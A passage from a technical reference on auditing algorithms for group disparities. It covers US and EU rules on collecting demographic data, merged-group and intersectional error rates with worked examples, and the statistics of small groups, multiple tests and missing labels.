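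The CFPB's *Small Business Lending Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) also reduces the number of lenders and loans covered. A lender now has to report only if it made at least 1,000 covered loans in each of two consecutive years, up from 100. A business counts as small if its annual revenue is $1 million or less, down from $5 million. The Bureau excluded merchant cash advances (in which a business sells part of its future sales for cash), farm lending and very small loans. It also removed the loan's price and the reasons for refusal from the data lenders must report. An auditor could use these records to detect a gap in approvals, but not the disparities in approved borrowers' rates that Coots and colleagues found.

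The Bureau argues that a long-term data collection should start small. Smaller lenders had warned that they would struggle with a complex rule, and the Bureau thought this could lower data quality and disrupt lending. It also wanted the demographic questions to match executive branch policy, including a 2025 order directing agencies to treat sex as binary and remove questions about gender identity. The Bureau says it may expand the rule later, as Congress and regulators did with the mortgage data requirements over 50 years.

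NCRC, a coalition that campaigns for lending in underserved communities, responds that cutting data collection would save lenders little because it costs them little. An incremental approach can also be slow, as the mortgage precedent shows. Lenders did not report individual applicants' race until 15 years after the mortgage law passed, and applicants could not identify themselves as Korean or Vietnamese for another 28 years.

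The reduced data would still be much better than none, because owners' own answers would avoid the errors that Greenwald and colleagues found when race is inferred in small business lending.

### Sensitive data under the EU AI Act

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A European employer can therefore usually compare men with women more easily than it can compare ethnic groups. Inferring ethnicity from surnames may not avoid the prohibition, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive attribute can also be special-category data.

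The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, created an exception for detecting and correcting bias. Van Bekkum's *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (2024) discusses it as a response to a clash between antidiscrimination law and data protection law. The original exception covered only providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop AI for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since July 27, 2026, replaced it with a broader exception, Article 4a.

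Article 4a also covers deployers, the organizations that use an AI system, and it extends to systems and models that are not high-risk. The regulation gives the example of a tool that scores applications for public permits. For these additional organizations, the suspected bias must be likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article does not oblige them to look for bias, whereas Article 10 of the Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to do so.

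Everyone who relies on the exception must show that using the sensitive data is "strictly necessary." (The European Commission's 2025 proposal said only "necessary," so summaries based on it describe a looser test.) Six conditions apply:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits restrict reuse of the data, and the organization applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymization, which replaces names with codes.
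- Only authorized people have access, under confidentiality obligations, and the organization documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not work.

Suppose a company that sells software for screening job applicants wants to know whether the software rejects qualified people of Turkish origin too often. To test only how the software reacts to Turkish names, the company could submit invented applications that are identical except for the name. The first condition would then rule out using real people's ethnicity. The case for using sensitive data is much stronger if the company wants the false negative rate among real applicants, because invented applications cannot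 provide that rate.

The software company would still have to obtain the data. Employers usually deal with the applicants, and the condition on access by other parties seems to prevent an employer from passing ethnicity data to its supplier. Extending the exception to deployers helps because the employer can now run the test itself. Read literally, the same condition would also stop an independent auditor from seeing individual records, though the employer could still calculate the rates and share them. The requirement to delete the data also makes it difficult for a later auditor to check the work.

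### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, regulates software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's judgment in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The city's rules require the auditor to compare men with women, and to compare seven racial and ethnic categories: Hispanic or Latino, White, Black or African American, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Asian, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. The last six exclude Hispanic people, as in most US civil rights reporting. The auditor must also test each of the 14 combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. The law does not require comparisons by age or disability.

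For each group, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, the same figure that employment regulators compare with 80%:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most selected group

When a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the whole sample's median. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

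Auditors may leave a group out of these ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. They must explain why and still publish the group's size and selection rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. But the threshold is a share of the data, so an auditor with records of 100,000 applicants could omit a group of 1,900, which is easily enough to measure a selection rate.

The city does not allow auditors to infer race or sex, so they must use information that applicants provided. This rule avoids errors from inferred labels but can leave a large share of applicants out of the results. The summary must report how many of the people assessed by the tool are in an unknown category. If an employer lacks enough data of its own, its auditor can use test data or records from other employers that use the same tool.

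The law has had limited practical effect so far. *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, found only 18 published audits on the websites of 391 employers. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers could not tell how many of those without a published audit were breaking it.

### Insurers and inferred race

Insurance regulators have been more willing to accept inferred race, partly because insurers usually don't ask customers about it. A 2021 Colorado law prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and several other attributes. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a rule that would require life insurers to estimate each applicant's race with BIFSG, which uses names and place of residence, and then compare approvals and prices by race. If a group's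 approval rate was at least five percentage points below that of white applicants, and the difference was statistically significant, the insurer would have to test which outside data contributed to the gap.

In a 2024 letter, New York State's financial regulator said it expects insurers to test for disparities in any protected group whose members they can identify from data they already have or can reasonably infer with accepted statistical methods. It suggests several measures, including the impact ratio, but does not prescribe one method for inferring race.

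A company could therefore have to rely on applicants' own answers when it audits its hiring software in New York City, but use inferred race when it audits its insurance pricing. The difference is reasonable because many employers already invite applicants to state their race on a voluntary form, whereas a ban on inferred labels would probably have left many insurers with no race data to test.

### The argument over collecting the data

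Companies are often not legally required to record race and have several reasons not to. For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (2021), McKane Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or related problems, mostly in companies. Many could not get the demographic data they wanted. They cited privacy law, employers' worries about liability and public reaction, and doubts about the accuracy of people's answers as obstacles.

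The main argument for collecting demographic data is that harm can otherwise go unnoticed. Removing race from a model's inputs does not solve the problem, because other inputs, such as an applicant's address, can carry much of the same information. Without demographic labels, a company and its regulators have difficulty finding out whether other inputs are standing in for race. The company may prefer not to know, since evidence of a disparity could be used against it in court.

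The arguments against collection are also serious. A database that records religion or sexual orientation can expose people to violence or blackmail if it leaks. Governments have misused demographic data collected for other purposes. In 1942 the US Army used census tables to help locate Japanese Americans for internment. Those tables contained no names, so anonymizing records does not remove every danger.

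In *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), Andrus and Sarah Villeneuve describe further risks to groups as a whole. Collecting more data can expand surveillance of people whom institutions already watch closely and impose categories they reject. An organization might also use the data to satisfy its own definition of fairness without asking the people affected whether that definition addresses the harm they experience.

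People with the most reason to fear misuse of their demographic data may be the least willing to provide it. A company could then collect sensitive data and still lack reliable figures for the groups it most needs to check. Asking people to trust the company more is a weak response, particularly if it has not committed to fixing the disparities it finds.

Collecting demographic data is easiest to justify when the decision has serious consequences, such as whether someone gets a mortgage, and the organization must act on the results. It is much harder to justify for an app that wants its users' ethnicity to publish a diversity report. Much of the danger depends on who can see the data, so restricting access can reduce it without a ban on collection.

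### Keeping the label away from the decision-maker

The small business lending rule includes a "firewall" that generally bars employees who make credit decisions from seeing applicants' demographic answers. If a lender decides that an employee should have access and that separating the roles isn't feasible, it must notify the applicant. Smaller lenders may find it difficult to separate the roles because the same person often takes the application and decides on it. Mortgage lenders have no equivalent requirement, and the employee who discusses the loan may be the one who records the applicant's race.

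Airbnb, the home rental company, uses an outside organization to keep race separate from its users' accounts. In 2020 it began measuring whether hosts in the United States accept guests of different races at different rates. Hosts can respond to a guest's name and photo but don't know how the guest would fill in a census form, so Airbnb measures perceived race. Sid Basu and colleagues described the method in *Measuring Discrepancies in Airbnb Guest Acceptance Rates Using Anonymized Demographic Data* (2020). In outline, it works as follows:

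1. Airbnb selects a sample of guests and gives each record a temporary code.
2. It simplifies their booking histories so that at least five guests share each combination of values, such as three acceptances and one rejection.
3. It sends the guests' first names and profile photos to an outside partner, without their booking histories.
4. The partner's staff record the race they perceive and return the labels without the names or photos.
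5. Airbnb combines the labels with the simplified histories and changes some labels if everyone with the same history has the same perceived race. Otherwise, anyone who knew a guest's history could work out the label.
6. Analysts compare acceptance rates using the combined file, which does not identify individual guests.

The changes in the second and fifth steps make the results less precise, but only slightly in the researchers' simulations. In 2022 Airbnb reported that guests perceived as Black had succeeded in 91.4% of their attempts to book in the United States in 2021, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white.

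The method still requires guests to trust Airbnb and its partner, and the partner's staff may perceive a guest's race differently from the host. It also works better for large groups than for small ones. If the sample has only four guests of a particular race, changing one label could noticeably alter that group's measured acceptance rate.

*Blind Justice* (2018), by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, shows how a company and a regulator could use cryptography to check a model for disparities without either seeing users' sensitive attributes. Each user splits the attribute into two random-looking numbers and sends one to each organisation. Neither number reveals the attribute on its own, but the organisations can use both to calculate group statistics together. The protection fails if the organisations secretly combine their numbers, and the method can't detect users who give false answers.

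## What merging groups hides

When small business lenders start reporting in 2028, they will record both Korean and Vietnamese owners as "Asian." An auditor can calculate only one error rate for everyone with that label. This rate is an average, so a model that works badly for part of the group can still look acceptable if it works well for the rest.

### The arithmetic of a merged error rate

Suppose a lender's trial includes 1,000 Asian applicants who would repay, of whom 800 are Korean and 200 are Vietnamese. The model refuses 64 of the Korean applicants (8%) and 56 of the Vietnamese applicants (28%). In total it refuses 120 of the 1,000, so the false negative rate for Asian applicants is 12%. If the model also refuses 12% of the white applicants who would repay, an auditor who has only the labels "Asian" and "white" will find no disparity, even though the model is three and a half times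 as likely to refuse a creditworthy Vietnamese applicant as a creditworthy Korean one.

The general formula follows from adding up the mistakes. If granular group k contains n_k people who would repay, and the model refuses m_k of them, then

FNR(coarse) = (m₁ + m₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Each m_k equals n_k × FNR_k, so this is the same as

FNR(coarse) = w₁ × FNR₁ + w₂ × FNR₂ + …, where w_k = n_k / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

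In the example, 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 28% = 12%. For the false negative rate, the weights are the groups' shares of the people who would repay. For the false positive rate, they are shares of the people who would default, and for the selection rate, they are shares of all applicants.

The smaller a granular group is, the worse its treatment can be without showing up in the average. If Vietnamese applicants make up 20% of the relevant cases and the coarse refusal rate is 12%, the Vietnamese rate could be as high as 60%. If they make up 5%, the model could refuse all of them and about 7% of the others, and the coarse rate would still be 12%.

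A coarse rate also depends on the mix of applicants. If a second lender used the same model but had equal numbers of creditworthy Korean and Vietnamese applicants, the model would still refuse 8% of the Korean applicants and 28% of the Vietnamese applicants, but the Asian rate would be 18%. An auditor would report a gap of six percentage points between Asian and white applicants at the second lender and none at the first, although the model's error rate for each granular group is the same at both.

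Merging places can also hide part of a gap between groups. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) audited a model that predicts where people will go next, and estimated the model's accuracy for a typical member of each racial group. Estimates based on results for small postal areas were 39.0% for white people and 33.5% for Black people, a gap of 5.5 percentage points. Estimates based on results for whole counties were 38.3% and 35.1%, a gap of 3.2 points.

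### Variation between groups and within them

An auditor who has granular labels can calculate how much a coarse comparison would have missed. Let r be the error rate for everyone, R_g the rate for coarse group g, and r_k the rate for granular group k. Let W_g and w_k be the groups' shares of all the relevant cases. The total variation then splits exactly into two parts:

Σ w_k (r_k − r)² = Σ W_g (R_g − r)² + Σ w_k (r_k − R_g)²

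The first term on the right is the variation between coarse groups, and the second is the variation within them. An auditor with only coarse labels can calculate only the first.

If the example also includes 1,000 creditworthy white applicants, treated as a single group with a 12% error rate, the variance between the white and Asian groups is zero, because the Asian rate is also 12%. The variance within the groups is 0.4 × (8 − 12)² + 0.1 × (28 − 12)² = 32, in squared percentage points. If the white rate were 10% instead, the variance between groups would be 1 and the variance within them would still be 32. The auditor would then find a disparity of two percentage points, which accounts for only 3% of the total variance.

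Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply this kind of split to individuals. They give each person a number for the benefit received from a decision, such as 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, and measure how unequally the model distributes those benefits. In their experiments, they measure this inequality as the variance of the benefits divided by twice the square of their mean. To find the part between groups, they replace each person's benefit with their group's average and measure the inequality that remains. *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* (2026) uses the same method for recommendation systems, where the benefit is how prominently the system displays each provider's items.

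For the fifteen loan applicants at the start of this reference, none of the inequality in approvals is between white and Asian applicants, because the model approved 60% of each group. If Korean and Vietnamese applicants are counted separately, 11% of the inequality is between groups. The other 89% is between people with the same label, and much of it may be justified, since a lender has good reason to approve some Korean applicants and refuse others. Variation within a coarse group is therefore more worrying when it follows granular groups than when it only separates individuals.

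Speicher and colleagues also proved that dividing existing groups by another attribute never reduces the inequality between groups, and usually increases it. In their experiments, methods that removed gaps between groups sometimes increased inequality within groups enough to raise total inequality. An organization that adjusts its model until rates match across coarse groups could therefore leave some of the smaller groups within them worse off than before.

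### Emergency patients in Boston

*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence of what coarse racial categories hide. It uses records of 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients reported their own race at registration and could choose either a broad category such as "Asian" or a narrower one such as "Asian - Chinese."

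The researchers compared four coarse groups and 26 granular ones. Many patients gave only a broad answer, so the researchers treated them as a separate granular group within each coarse group.

| Coarse group | Patients | Granular groups | Visits by patients who gave only the broad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 126,000 | 6 | 92% |
| Black | 32,000 | 4 | 83% |
| Hispanic/Latino | 14,000 | 11 | 9% |
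| Asian | 11,000 | 5 | 39% |

They tested five risk scores. Two were formulas that hospitals already use to identify patients in danger, based on age and vital signs. The other three were models that the researchers trained on 64 pieces of information, including age, sex, vital signs, medical history and the severity score given by a nurse on arrival. One model predicted admission to the hospital (about 45% of visits), another predicted death in the hospital or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (6%), and the third predicted a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of discharge (3%).

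The researchers measured performance by false negative rate, false positive rate, AUROC and AUPRC. A "positive" is now a patient who has the predicted outcome. AUROC is the chance that a random patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient who doesn't. AUPRC summarizes how well the scores identify patients who have the outcome without flagging too many others. To measure uncertainty, the researchers trained and tested each model on 1,000 random divisions of the data. They also tightened their significance tests to account for making 312 comparisons between a granular group and its coarse group.

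Across the three trained models, at least one granular group differed significantly from its coarse group in 34 of the 48 combinations of outcome, measure and coarse group. The admission model, for example, had a lower AUPRC for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and a higher AUPRC for Salvadoran patients. A more complex type of model produced nearly the same pattern.

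Movva and colleagues then compared how much performance varied between coarse groups and within them. For each of the 12 pairs of outcome and measure, they calculated the standard deviation of performance across the four coarse groups. They then calculated it across the granular groups inside each coarse group and averaged the four results. The variation within coarse groups was larger in 9 of the 12 pairs, and more than twice as large in some.

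This comparison weights every granular group equally, so 586 Portuguese patients count as much as the 117,000 who answered only "White." The result describes how much groups differ, but it doesn't show that most patients belong to a group with results far from the coarse average.

Small groups also give noisier estimates, which could exaggerate the variation within coarse groups. To check this, the researchers randomly reduced the coarse groups to about 15% of their original size, making the average coarse group as small as the average granular one. The variation within coarse groups was still larger for the same nine pairs. Matching the average size doesn't fully correct for noise in the smallest groups, such as the 250 Cuban patients, but the significance tests also indicate that many of the differences are real.

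A coarse label can hide a model's worse performance for a smaller group within it. Following census guidelines, Movva and colleagues counted the 820 Brazilian patients as White and not Hispanic, a classification that some researchers dispute. The models had a significantly lower AUPRC for Brazilian patients than for White patients overall on all three outcomes. The hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than other White patients, and the admission model underestimated their risk. It therefore missed a larger share of those who were admitted but also raised fewer false alarms.

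Brazilian patients made up 0.6% of visits by White patients. Even if the model had missed every admitted Brazilian patient, the false negative rate for White patients would have risen by less than one percentage point. Moving Brazilian patients to the Hispanic group would have helped only a little, because they would have made up about 4% of its visits.

### Why the scores performed differently

A shortage of examples from a group, a common explanation for a model's poor performance, did not explain much here. For hospital admission and for death or intensive care, none of the four measures was significantly correlated with the size of the granular group, but for return visits, two were.

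How often each group had the outcome mattered more. Groups with unusual outcome rates, including Brazilian, Korean and Southeast Asian patients, often had unusual model performance too. Across the 26 groups, outcome rates were correlated with AUPRC and with both error rates, but not with AUROC. Some of this correlation follows from how the measures are defined. If people in one group are generally at lower risk, fewer of them will score above a fixed threshold, and the model will tend to miss more of those who do have the outcome. This can happen even when the scores are accurate. But calibration also varied between groups. The models were well calibrated for patients as a whole, yet in 8 of the 12 combinations of coarse group and outcome, at least one granular group's calibration differed significantly from that of its coarse group.

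Granular groups also arrived with different medical problems. Hypothyroidism was about three times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients, and alcohol abuse was about three and a half times as common among Korean patients. Black patients who named a more specific group, such as Cape Verdean, had fewer other illnesses than those who answered only "Black." Movva and colleagues suggest that more of the patients who named a specific group may have been immigrants, who are often healthier than people born in the United States.

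Finally, the same information could mean different things for different groups. The researchers fitted one statistical model that gave each granular group its own average risk, and a second that also let the weight of each symptom or measurement vary by group. The second model fitted significantly better for every coarse group, both when predicting admission and when predicting death or intensive care. In three of the four coarse groups, for example, the relationship between a nurse's severity score and death or intensive care depended on the patient's granular group.

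The study's main limitation is that all the data came from one hospital. Brazilian patients in Boston may differ from those in Florida, and another hospital might admit patients by different criteria. The study is strong evidence that coarse categories can hide large differences in performance, but its results can't be used to predict which groups a model will perform poorly for elsewhere.

### Equal by race and by sex, unequal at their intersections

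Merging also happens when an auditor checks one attribute at a time, since the group "Black applicants" combines women and men. The earlier example of 400 loan applications had equal approval rates by race and by sex but not at the intersections, and the same can happen with error rates. Suppose a lender's file contains 200 creditworthy people at each intersection, and the model has these false negative rates:

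| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25% | 5% | 15% |
| White | 5% | 25% | 15% |
| Both races | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The model refuses 50 of the 200 creditworthy Black women and 10 of the 200 creditworthy white women, although its refusal rate is 15% for each race and each sex.

When the four intersections are of equal size, rates are equal by race and by sex exactly when opposite corners of the table match. If the overall rate is r, two opposite corners can have a rate of r + d and the other two r − d, for any d that keeps the rates between 0% and 100%. Comparing rates by race alone or by sex alone reveals nothing about d. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the most extreme case, a model that approves every Black man and every white woman and nobody else. It approves 50% of each race and each sex. They call this "fairness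 gerrymandering," after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one side.

*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) notes that if a rate is the same at every intersection of race and sex, it must also be the same for each race and each sex. This is because the average of identical numbers is that number. Checking intersections is therefore a stricter test than checking race and sex separately.

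### Intersections in intensive care

Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden differences of this kind in *Beyond Demographic Balance*. They trained a model to predict which intensive care patients would die, using MIMIC-IV, a public database of patient records from the same Boston hospital. They tested it on 4,400 stays, 494 of which ended in death. Combining five ethnic categories, two genders and three types of insurance produced 30 groups of 9 to 817 patients.

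The results for White patients are the most reliable because the groups are large. The table leaves out two smaller intersectional groups of patients insured by Medicaid, the public program for people with low incomes.

| White patients | Number | Deaths | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,997 | 304 | 25% | 21% |
| Women, Medicare | 680 | 86 | 29% | 22% |
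| Women, other insurance | 543 | 41 | 32% | 15% |
| Men, Medicare | 797 | 101 | 22% | 23% |
| Men, other insurance | 817 | 64 | 27% | 19% |

The false negative rates differ by up to ten percentage points, but with so few deaths this could be chance. The differences in false positive rates are less likely to be chance, because each rate comes from about 500 to 750 survivors. But Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so differences between insurance types may be due to age.

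The contrast among Black patients was larger but much less certain. The model missed about 20% of deaths among Black patients overall. It missed one of 18 deaths among Black women with Medicare and three of five among Black women with other insurance. If it had predicted one more death in the second group, that group's false negative rate would have fallen from 60% to 40%. Among patients in the "Other" ethnic category, the false positive rate was 37% for women with Medicare and 21% for women with other insurance.

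These figures show that an average for one attribute can hide different error rates even in groups of several hundred people. They don't extend the findings of Movva and colleagues to a second hospital. The study also kept "Asian" as a single category, and only one intersectional group of Asian patients had at least five deaths, so it provides little evidence about differences among Asian patients.

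### When a finer split matters

One objection is that every grouping hides something. Vietnamese applicants include women and men, recent immigrants and people born in the United States, and each of these groups can be divided again. In *Are "Intersectionally Fair" AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) argues that auditors who seek equal rates across subgroups must either keep splitting until each group contains one person or stop at a point that others can call arbitrary. Thirty attributes with two values each produce more than a billion intersections.

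Requiring equal error rates for every possible subgroup is also unworkable. As Kearns and colleagues point out, the people a model misclassified are themselves a subgroup, with an error rate of 100%. Even dividing applicants at random will usually produce groups with slightly different error rates. Finding more variation after splitting a group is therefore not enough to justify the split.

Group size is also a poor criterion. Kearns and colleagues multiply each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population, partly because estimates for small groups are unreliable. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) object in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that this lowers the standard for minorities. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall but only 15% accurate for a group that makes up 1% of the population. Weighting reduces the gap from 70 percentage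 points to 0.7, so an auditor who tolerates a weighted gap of one point would pass the model.

A better reason to split a group is that its parts have different outcome rates. An auditor can often check this before testing the model, for instance by comparing how often Korean and Vietnamese borrowers have repaid. In the Boston data, subgroups with unusual outcome rates tended to have unusual error rates too. Outcome rates can therefore help an auditor choose which subgroups to test, but they don't prove that the model is at fault.

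The case against merging groups is stronger if the same information predicts different outcomes for different groups, because a model that gives it one weight for everybody will be wrong for at least some groups. Developers can compare statistical models, as Movva and colleagues did, or train one model on a merged group and others on its parts. *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness* (2025) reports a test of the second kind for software that classifies skin images. Training on a mixture of lighter skin types, with the total number of images held constant, reduced the AUROC for the lightest types from 0.87 to 0.84. The decline for the slightly darker types was not significant, so the evidence of harm from merging is clearer for the lightest types.

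Developers may have good reasons to train a model on coarser groups than they use to test it. In *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022) trained several fairness methods on California census data, using broad and narrow versions of the category "Asian Pacific Islander." The level of detail that worked best varied by method and was hard to predict. The researchers still recommend that developers generally evaluate a model on as many known groups as possible.

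A split is also worthwhile if the groups would need different remedies. If a model's scores are simply too low for Vietnamese applicants, the lender could recalibrate them by adding the same amount to each. That would not change the applicants' order, so if the model also ranked Vietnamese applicants badly against one another, the lender would need better information or a different model. For health care, *Role and Use of Race in AI/ML Models Related to Health* (2025) recommends analyzing performance within racial groups and examining the causes of any differences. It also suggests considering separate models if making a single model fair would make it perform unacceptably for some groups.

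The wrong remedy can be ineffective or harmful. Al Noman and colleagues retrained the final part of their model on equal numbers of patients from every intersection, and the retrained model still produced the uneven error rates above. They also tried giving some patients more weight in training. This nearly eliminated false alarms, but the model then missed more than half of the deaths in the typical test for each ethnic group.

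These criteria make the choice of groups less arbitrary but don't fully determine it. Kong imagines a hiring model that favors Asian men with work visas and degrees from the East Coast over Asian men with US citizenship and degrees from the West Coast, because the first group did better at the company in the past. The difference in past success would justify a closer look, but deciding whether it was a coincidence or the result of unfair promotions would require knowledge of the company that isn't in the data.

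The criteria also work only for recorded groups. Kong discusses airport body scanners that require the operator to select "male" or "female" and then flag bodies that don't match the selection. Nonbinary travelers may set off more false alarms, but the system has no category for them. An auditor therefore can't use its records to calculate their false alarm rate or decide whether they need a separate group. The first evidence of a problem has to come from another source, such as travelers' complaints.

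## Small groups, blank fields and wrong entries

A form with separate boxes for Korean and Vietnamese applicants makes a finer audit possible but doesn't guarantee one. The lender may have too few Vietnamese applicants to measure the error rate for them. Some may leave the question blank, and an employee may tick the wrong box for others. These problems tend to be worst for the small groups that the extra boxes are meant to reveal.

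### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a hospital's model misses more patients in one group than in another. Even if the model works equally well for both groups, chance will usually make the measured rates differ. The auditor therefore chooses a significance level, which is the chance of reporting a gap when none exists, and a power, which is the chance of detecting a gap of a given size when it does exist. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. If the true miss rates are p₁ and p₂, each group needs about

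n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients who have the outcome. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. To tell a miss rate of 10% from one of 15%, the auditor needs 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 per group. Patients without the outcome don't count, because the model can't miss something that didn't happen.

A group can be large enough to audit for one outcome and far too small for another. The 250 Cuban patients in the data used by Movva and colleagues made 779 visits. About 6% of all visits ended in death or intensive care, and at that rate the Cuban patients would account for about 47 cases. With 47 cases in each of two groups, an auditor would have only an 11% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 10% and 15%. Reaching 680 cases would take more than 11,000 visits. Hospital admissions are much more common,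 and the same 779 visits would include about 350.

Rearranging the formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest gap that a sample is likely to reveal:

p₂ − p₁ = 2.8 × √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n)

With 47 cases per group and a miss rate of 10% in one of them, the other group's rate would have to be about 33%. A larger comparison group helps only up to a point. Even if the auditor knew the first group's rate exactly, the second group's rate would have to be about 28%. (The formula is only approximate for samples this small.)

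Some groups are too small for any disparity to be statistically significant. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "resolution limit." If a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all refused, before an auditor can conclude that the model disadvantages it. If the group had only 20 members, a model with no disparity would still refuse all of them about 12% of the time, so the auditor could not rule out chance.

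Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that a finding of no significant gap may mean only that the group was too small, and that the printed result looks the same as when no gap exists. They tested an audit on synthetic patient records with 15 attributes, such as race, income and insurance. The number of significant results for an attribute correlated at 0.56 with the size of its gap, but at 0.78 with the gap's size relative to its minimum detectable effect.

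*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a gap that chance can't plausibly explain. The score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval, or zero if the interval includes zero. A 12-point gap with an interval of 3 to 21 points scores 3, while a 20-point gap with an interval of −5 to 45 scores 0. This helps developers avoid making a model less accurate to correct gaps caused by chance. For an auditor, though, the second group's score of 0 leaves open whether the gap is real. Anyone who publishes such a score should also give the group's size, the interval and the minimum detectable effect.

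### Testing many groups at once

Finer categories also mean more comparisons, and each one can produce a false alarm. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level and the model treats every group equally, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Chance alone can also produce a large gap between the highest and lowest rates. If ten groups each have 100 relevant cases and a true miss rate of 10%, the highest and lowest measured rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average.

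The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, each gap must be significant at the 0.25% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but detecting the difference between 10% and 15% takes about 1,300 cases per group instead of 680. Movva and colleagues used this correction, so they may have missed some real differences.

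Roy and colleagues used a less strict method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the gaps an auditor reports. A gap's p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. The auditor ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and reports the first k gaps. Suppose that in 20 tests the three smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.006, and the rest are above 0.05. The auditor would report one gap using Bonferroni and three using Benjamini-Hochberg.

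The less strict method is reasonable when auditors are looking for problems to investigate further, since a false alarm then only creates some extra work. Auditors can also make fewer comparisons by deciding in advance which groups they have most reason to worry about.

### Estimates that borrow from other groups

In practice, auditors tend to leave very small groups out or merge them into a category such as "other," according to *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024). Partial pooling keeps a small group separate but moves its estimated rate toward the rate for everyone, or for similar groups. In its simplest form:

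estimate = w × (the group's own rate) + (1 − w) × (the overall rate), where w = n / (n + k)

Here n is the number of relevant cases in the group. The constant k is the variance of individual results divided by the variance of the true rates between groups, so an auditor pools less when the true rates differ more. If the overall miss rate is 10% and the groups' true rates typically lie about three percentage points from it, k is 0.09 / 0.0009, or 100. The auditor then gives a group's own rate a weight of 91% if the group has 1,000 cases and 32% if it has 47.

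Pooling reduces noise but adds some bias. If the true miss rate in the group of 47 is 10%, its measured rate will typically be off by about 4.4 percentage points, and the pooled estimate by only 1.4. But if the model misses 30% of this group, including 14 of the 47 cases in the sample, the pooled estimate is 16%, which makes a gap of 20 points look like 6. Pooling can therefore work well for most groups but hide the group with the largest disparity.

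*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) presents a more flexible version that uses the data to choose the amount of pooling. Its estimate for women over 64 can use data from other women and from other people over 64, while allowing for an effect specific to older women. If the data seem to show little such effect, the estimate will be close to a prediction from sex and age separately. That is risky when the harm occurs only at intersections. In the earlier lending example, where the false negative rate was 5% or 25% at each intersection, pooling by race and sex alone would give all four groups a rate of 15%.

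An organization can also use group averages from others that use the same model, without seeing their individual records. Khodak and colleagues found that averages from even one other organization improved the estimates. But they averaged accuracy over all groups, so the estimates for some groups could have become worse. An auditor who pools data should also publish the unpooled rates and the number of cases.

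### Blank fields

People leave race questions blank for many reasons, and sometimes the blank comes from whoever assigns the labels, as when a language model refuses to guess race from a name. What matters for an audit is whether the people with blank fields differ from the rest. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

- **Missing completely at random:** the blanks have nothing to do with the people concerned, as when a computer fault deletes a random tenth of the answers. The auditor has fewer cases, but the rates are still right on average.
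- **Missing at random, given the recorded data:** the chance of a blank depends only on information in the file, such as the model's decision. Dropping these people can bias the results, but the auditor can correct for it.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance of a blank depends on the missing answer itself, or on something else that the file doesn't contain. The auditor can't correct for this without outside information or an assumption.

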